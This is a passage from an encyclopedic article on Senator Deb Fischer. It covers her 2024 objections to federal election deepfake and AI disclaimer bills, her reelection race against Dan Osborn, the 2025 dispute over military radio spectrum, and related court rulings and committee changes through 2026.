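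The difference mattered because the bills would probably need 60 votes on the Senate floor, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024), and Democrats and their allies held 51 seats. The deepfake bill had three Republican co-sponsors, Josh Hawley, Susan Collins and Pete Ricketts, according to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. Ricketts, Nebraska's other senator, therefore disagreed with Fischer about the bill.

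Fischer backed the guidelines bill because she thought the country would benefit from learning how AI could help election workers with their jobs and with security. The bill also avoided her objections to the other two bills, since its guidelines were voluntary, left states in charge of their elections and did not restrict speech.

### The objections of July 31, 2024

With fewer than 100 days left before the election, Klobuchar tried to pass the deepfake and disclaimer bills by unanimous consent. Each request would have adopted the committee's version and passed the bill in one step, without debate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, urged the Senate to agree.

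Fischer objected to both bills. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 2770* (2024), she said she shared the concern about deepfakes but called the first bill "overly broad." She argued that it would prohibit ads made with common image and video editing programs, and that its vague terms would chill protected speech. She also complained that it reused parts of the For the People Act, a large Democratic bill on voting and campaign finance that had failed in the Senate.

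Her objection to the disclaimer bill was shorter. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she compared it to two other failed bills that she considered partisan burdens on speech. The Honest Ads Act would have extended disclosure rules for broadcast ads to the internet, and the DISCLOSE Act would have made political groups name their large donors. "Partisan" poorly describes the Honest Ads Act, which Republicans John McCain and later Lindsey Graham co-sponsored. Fischer said she would welcome a "thoughtful policy proposal" on deepfakes, but did not describe one.

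Her objections stopped both bills that day, but McConnell or Cruz could have objected in her place, and Schumer could still have scheduled ordinary votes. Klobuchar hoped to reach a compromise with Fischer in the fall, at least on disclaimers, but neither bill became law.

### How much the bills would have covered

Klobuchar replied that lawyers from both parties had drafted the deepfake bill narrowly, with exceptions for parody and news. She also doubted that Hawley, its lead Republican sponsor, would support anything radical or overly broad. Hawley's support is a fair answer to the charge of partisanship, but how much the bills covered depends on their wording.

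Neither bill would have restricted an ordinary cropped photograph. The deepfake bill applied only where AI had added, combined or replaced content, or generated something inauthentic. The disclaimer bill exempted cropping, resizing and color changes unless they fundamentally changed what a reasonable person would understand. Fischer overstated her claim about common editing programs, because using one would not have broken either bill's rules unless the result was also misleading.

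At the hearing, Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether a ban might apply if Biden's campaign used AI to make him look younger, and Chilson thought it could. The deepfake bill covered a candidate's "appearance" as well as speech, so a court would have had to decide when making a candidate look younger left a fundamentally different impression.

Days before Fischer raised her objections, Elon Musk had posted a parody video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. Klobuchar accepted that the deepfake bill would not cover the video because it was a parody. She cited it as a reason to pass the disclaimer bill, which she sponsored and which had no parody exception. But the committee had limited that bill to paid communications, so an unpaid post would probably not have needed a disclaimer.

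The deepfake bill would clearly have covered a robocall like the one in New Hampshire in early 2024, which imitated Biden's voice and told Democrats not to vote in the primary. The call used AI to make a candidate appear to say something he had not said, in order to influence an election, and none of the bill's exceptions applied. If someone had paid for the call, the disclaimer bill would also have required a notice, though a person trying to trick voters would have been very unlikely to include one.

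Fischer's objection to the bill's vague terms was stronger. The deepfake bill defined "deceptive" media but banned only "materially deceptive" media, and it did not define "materially," satire or parody. Simon had told the committee that courts could apply a materiality test, as they do in other fields. That may be true, but a campaign has to decide whether to run an ad before any court has ruled on it.

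The bill also covered more than advertising, because its ban applied to anyone who knowingly distributed the material, paid or not. In *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech*, McConnell (2024) objected that modern campaign finance law had never regulated unpaid political speech.

### Supreme Court rulings and state law

Klobuchar argued that the disclaimer bill was legally sound because the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. McConnell replied that political disclaimers had always disclosed who was paying for or endorsing an ad, not how it was made. The rulings support the bill by analogy, since a cloned voice can mislead voters about who is speaking, but they do not settle the question.

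They give the deepfake bill less support because it was a ban. Potter argued that nobody has a First Amendment right to defraud voters. Cohn answered that fraud normally requires proof that someone relied on a lie and suffered harm, which the bill did not require.

Fischer also thought this kind of regulation should be left to the states. At the markup, she argued that campaigns could already use state laws against fraudulent or defamatory ads, whether or not the ads were made with AI. She said those laws might get an ad removed faster than the "federalized enforcement process in these bills."

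Her point about speed was stronger against the disclaimer bill, which relied on the FEC. Potter, who supported new rules, had called the agency's enforcement slow and often gridlocked. The bill would have let people who filed complaints go to court if the FEC had not acted within 45 days, instead of the usual 120, but even 45 days is a long time near an election. The deepfake bill would have let candidates go straight to federal court and given priority to their requests for a court order. Its section on damages preserved their other remedies.

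Klobuchar replied that both bills concerned federal elections and left states free to regulate their own elections. That did not fully answer Fischer, because the bills would have amended the Federal Election Campaign Act, which can override state rules for federal races.

By Klobuchar's count, 18 states had passed laws on AI in elections by July 2024, including Texas, Florida, Mississippi and Alabama. Her list shows that such rules could win Republican support, but it also gave Fischer evidence that states were acting without Congress. Nebraska was among the 32 states without such a law. A candidate there would have had to rely on more general laws, such as defamation law, to get a deepfake taken down.

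## Third term and return to the majority, November 2024 to December 2026

### The race against Dan Osborn

Fischer won a third term on November 5, 2024, with 499,124 votes (53.2%) to Dan Osborn's 436,493 (46.5%). Her margin shrank from 19.1 points in 2018 to 6.7. This was the worst reelection result for a Republican senator from Nebraska since 1970.

Osborn, a Navy veteran and industrial mechanic who had led the 2021 strike at Kellogg's plant in Omaha, ran as an independent. He argued that the Senate was full of wealthy people who served corporate donors, and said he would not join either party's caucus. He supported abortion rights and legal marijuana, but also gun rights and tighter border security. He used Fischer's abandoned two-term pledge to portray her as a career politician. Fischer, whom Donald Trump had endorsed, pointed to Osborn's liberal donors and called him a Democrat in disguise.

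No Democrat was on the ballot to divide the opposition. The Nebraska Democratic Party had not run a candidate because it planned to endorse Osborn, but the day after the May primary he announced that he would not accept help from any party. Jane Kleeb, the state party's chair, said he had broken a promise to work with Democrats. She began looking for a write-in candidate, but the party eventually dropped the idea. The Legal Marijuana NOW Party's nominee, Kerry Eddy, withdrew in July and endorsed Osborn. A super PAC supporting Osborn had spent more than $30,000 helping her win her primary.

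Osborn also caught up in fundraising. By late April, Fischer had raised $5.7 million to his $800,000, but by mid-October each had raised about $8 million. Osborn then had $1.1 million left, and Fischer had less than $600,000. Outside groups spent millions more. Retire Career Politicians, a super PAC with funding from liberal groups, advertised for Osborn. In October the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, bought about $3 million of advertising for Fischer, in a state where the party rarely had to defend a seat.

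Polls differed on who was ahead. SurveyUSA had Osborn leading 50% to 44% in mid-October, and two weeks later the *New York Times* and Siena College had Fischer ahead 48% to 46%. She led by 2.4 points in the final average by the polling site 538, and she did better than most public polls suggested. Surveys by the Republican firm Torchlight Strategies were closer to the result, putting her seven points ahead in late October.

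The special election for Nebraska's other Senate seat, held the same day, helps show why Fischer's race was close. Pete Ricketts, the Republican incumbent, beat Democrat Preston Love Jr. by 25 points. Fischer received 85,979 fewer votes than Ricketts, so at least one in seven of his voters did not vote for her. Osborn got 66,498 more votes than Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential nominee. Osborn and Trump both carried Sarpy County, home of Offutt Air Force Base.

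Those figures don't show whether Fischer was a weak candidate or Osborn a strong one. Osborn's second campaign, against Ricketts in November 2026, suggests that he was the bigger factor. Ricketts won again (Hubbard, 2026, *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects*), but by only 5.7 points. The comparison is imperfect because 2026 was a much better year for Democrats nationally. Still, Ricketts had easily beaten a Democrat before, and he had nearly as much trouble with Osborn as Fischer did.

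### Why McConnell became Rules chair

Republicans gained four seats and control of the Senate in the 2024 elections. A committee's ranking member usually becomes chair when control changes, and on November 14 *Shaping the 119th Congress* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, listed Fischer as the likely chair of the Rules Committee. A week later, Mitch McConnell announced that he would take the post.

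McConnell had served on the Rules Committee longer than Fischer, but he had been the Republicans' Senate leader since 2007. Giving up that job in January 2025 left him free to lead committees again. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Appoints Key Subcommittee Leaders* explains his return as chair of the defense appropriations subcommittee this way, and the explanation fits the Rules Committee just as well.

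McConnell said his reasons were to defend the Senate as an institution and protect political speech in elections. He said Fischer had "done an outstanding job advancing these causes," according to States Newsroom's *McConnell to step down as U.S. Senate GOP leader* (2024). He had voted against the deepfake and disclaimer bills in 2024, so the choice of chair probably made little difference to their prospects.

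Fischer stayed on the Rules Committee, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, succeeded her as ranking member. She also sat on Armed Services, Appropriations, Commerce, Agriculture and Ethics, according to *Deb Fischer*, a profile by the research organization MITRE. She became a deputy whip under John Barrasso of Wyoming, who was responsible for rounding up Republican votes. She returned as chair of the Strategic Forces subcommittee, where she had long argued for replacing the country's nuclear weapons.

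In February 2025 she also became chair of the Commerce Committee's subcommittee on telecommunications and media, according to the North Platte Post's *Fischer Announces Commerce Subcommittee Assignments & Chairmanship* (2025). One of her subcommittees now oversaw missile defense, which depends on radar, and the other oversaw the airwaves that wireless companies wanted for faster mobile service. These interests came into conflict within months.

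### The fight over military radio frequencies

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carries phone calls, broadcasts, satellite links and radar signals. Two systems using the same frequencies in the same place can interfere, so the government decides who may use each band. Since the 1990s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned many licenses to wireless companies. Its auction authority lapsed in March 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

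Republicans tried to restore that authority in 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. They used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass such bills with a simple majority. Auction revenue would also offset some of the bill's cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Spectrum Provisions in the House Reconciliation Bill (H.R. 1)* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the House version would reduce direct spending by $88 billion.

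Fischer and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who also sat on Armed Services, wanted to keep the bands from 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz (GHz) and from 7.4 to 8.4 GHz out of the auctions. In *Setting the Record Straight on How We Protected Defense Spectrum*, Fischer and Rounds (2025) argued that parts of these bands allow radars and sensors to track incoming ballistic missiles, and that the military could not get the same performance elsewhere on the spectrum. The upper band also carries military satellite communications.

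The House bill excluded the lower band from the frequencies the government had to find for auction. Fischer thought this was inadequate because the bill also restored the FCC's general auction authority without defining its limits. She said in Communications Daily's *Fischer Cannot Accept House Commerce's Reconciliation DOD Spectrum Protections as Is* (2025) that the commission could therefore "go outside" the list and sell the military's bands. She also doubted that auctions would be "the silver bullet" for paying for the bill.

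Her main opponent was Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz said he would prefer not to exclude any band, and he had long accused federal agencies of "spectrum squatting," according to Tampa Free Press' *Cell Phone Titans Clash With Cable Companies, Pentagon*. He argued that the United States would lose a technology race with China if it did not lead on spectrum, Roll Call reported. His committee's plan called for 800 megahertz (MHz) of newly available spectrum, compared with the House's 600 MHz. The committee estimated that the plan would raise $85 billion and promoted endorsements from the telecommunications industry.

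The two sides disagreed partly about whether phones and radars could share frequencies. The Pentagon had concluded in a 2023 study of the lower band that sharing would work only with technology and coordination systems that did not yet exist on the necessary scale. Supporters of auctions could treat that as an engineering problem, but Fischer and Rounds thought the risk to missile defense was not worth taking. Much of the evidence was secret, and Fischer referred to military assets "I can't tell you about," so outsiders could not easily check her claim.

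Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, shared the concern about defense. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House GOP Spectrum Giveaway Would Punch a Gaping Hole*, she attacked the House plan and cited Fischer's and Rounds's objections. Fischer and Rounds had more leverage than Cantwell because Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three of their own senators if every Democrat voted no. Rounds threatened to oppose the bill unless it protected both bands.

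In June, Cruz and Armed Services chair Roger Wicker reached a deal with Fischer and Rounds to protect both bands for the whole auction period. Trump publicly thanked Cruz, Wicker and Tom Cotton of Arkansas for it. But Fischer said the bill's text "does not accurately reflect the agreement struck in principle," according to The Hill's *Trump hails deal between senators on government-owned spectrum*, and negotiators kept working on the wording. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on July 1, with three Republicans opposed and Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it.

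The law, which Trump signed on July 4, restores the FCC's auction authority until 2034 and provides for the full 800 MHz that Cruz wanted, but puts both military bands off limits. The exclusion leaves only 275 of the 1,275 MHz available between 7.125 and 8.4 GHz, a range that wireless companies hoped to use for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The law firm Wiley's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Passes Restoring FCC Auction Authority* describes the range as a key candidate for 6G and notes that some of the excluded frequencies also have commercial uses.

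Cantwell still objected to the deal because it required auctions of spectrum near the frequencies that aircraft altimeters use to measure height. She said Congress was rushing ahead before regulators had finished new altimeter standards and without paying for safety upgrades. Fischer's amendments had addressed the military's bands but not this problem.

Fischer and Rounds declared the issue "settled for the next decade," which was premature because a ban on auctions does not prevent every change in how a band is used. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that would have let senior military officials veto modifications to the bands, despite opposition from the White House and the chair of the House committee responsible for telecommunications (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Passes Defense Bill Without Changes to Spectrum Language*, 2025).

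### State AI laws and the deepfake bills

The House version of the same tax and spending bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Cruz's Senate version instead tied a similar freeze to federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, Fischer joined a 99–1 vote to remove the freeze through an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote.

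Her vote was consistent with her 2024 argument that states should deal with deceptive political ads. But it is weak evidence of her views on AI, because the freeze had already lost so much support that Cruz voted to remove it too. Her argument had also relied mainly on general state laws against fraud and defamation, which a freeze on AI-specific rules would probably have left in place. The dispute over state AI laws continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

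The deepfake and disclaimer bills expired when the Congress that considered them ended in January 2025. Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake bill that March, and it went to the Rules Committee. McConnell now controlled the committee's agenda, so the bill had little chance of a vote.

Congress did pass a different law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025, so Fischer could have blocked that passage by objecting, but she did not. Some free-speech groups warned that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe, much as she had warned that campaigns would avoid lawful ads. But the act does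 not target political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

Courts meanwhile began to test state laws against election deepfakes. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of a California law that banned distributing certain deceptive election material, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel." The challenger, Christopher Kohls, had made the parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk shared that summer. Mendez struck down the law under the First Amendment in August 2025.

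That ruling supports Fischer's warning about broad bans on political deepfakes, though it does not prove that the federal bill would have failed in court. Klobuchar's bill covered only federal candidates and exempted parody, while California's law also covered material about election officials and voting equipment and required labels on parody. A court could still have objected to the federal bill's vague terms, as Fischer did.

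The California case only partly supports Fischer's reliance on the states. Mendez pointed to defamation and privacy suits as existing remedies, which is close to what Fischer had argued. But the First Amendment limits states as well as Congress, so state laws face the same constitutional problem. Mendez also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label some election deepfakes. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Only Congress can change Section 230, so states have less room to act against platforms than Fischer's argument implied.

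Minnesota makes it a crime to share some deepfakes to influence an election. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block the law, but she did not decide whether it was constitutional. She found that Kohls was not at risk of prosecution because his videos were parody, and that his fellow plaintiff, the Republican state legislator Mary Franson, had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. X, Musk's social media company, filed its own challenge that April.

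### The 2026 elections and her committee posts

Fischer was not on the ballot in November 2026, since her term runs until January 2031, but she will lose two subcommittee chairs because of the elections. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, for a majority of at least 54, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). They will take control in January 2027 and chair every committee and subcommittee, including Fischer's subcommittees on Strategic Forces and telecommunications. She could become the ranking member of either, as she was on Strategic Forces after Republicans lost the Senate in 2021.

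Fischer also worked on legislation for Nebraska's farmers. In March 2026 the Senate passed her bill to speed up disaster relief after wildfires, according to her office. In September she urged senators to pass a new farm bill that the Agriculture Committee had approved (Reyes, 2026, *Nebraska US Sen. Deb Fischer promotes new farm bill*).

K&L Gates expected the parties to work out most committee assignments informally before the new Congress met, so any account of Fischer's next posts is a projection. The top Republican position on Appropriations is open because Susan Collins of Maine lost her seat. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is seeking the position and has far more seniority than Fischer (Rowe, 2026, *Murkowski vying for ranking member on Senate Appropriations Committee*).

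Fischer has a better chance of leading the Republicans on the Rules Committee again. McConnell did not seek reelection and leaves the Senate in January. Cruz, Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito also outrank her there, but all three lead larger committees. If they keep those posts, seniority would make Fischer the ranking member, probably opposite Padilla as chair.

Padilla could then bring back the deepfake and disclaimer bills without needing Republican votes in committee. They would probably still need 60 votes on the Senate floor, and Collins, one of the deepfake bill's three Republican co-sponsors in 2024, will no longer be in the Senate.
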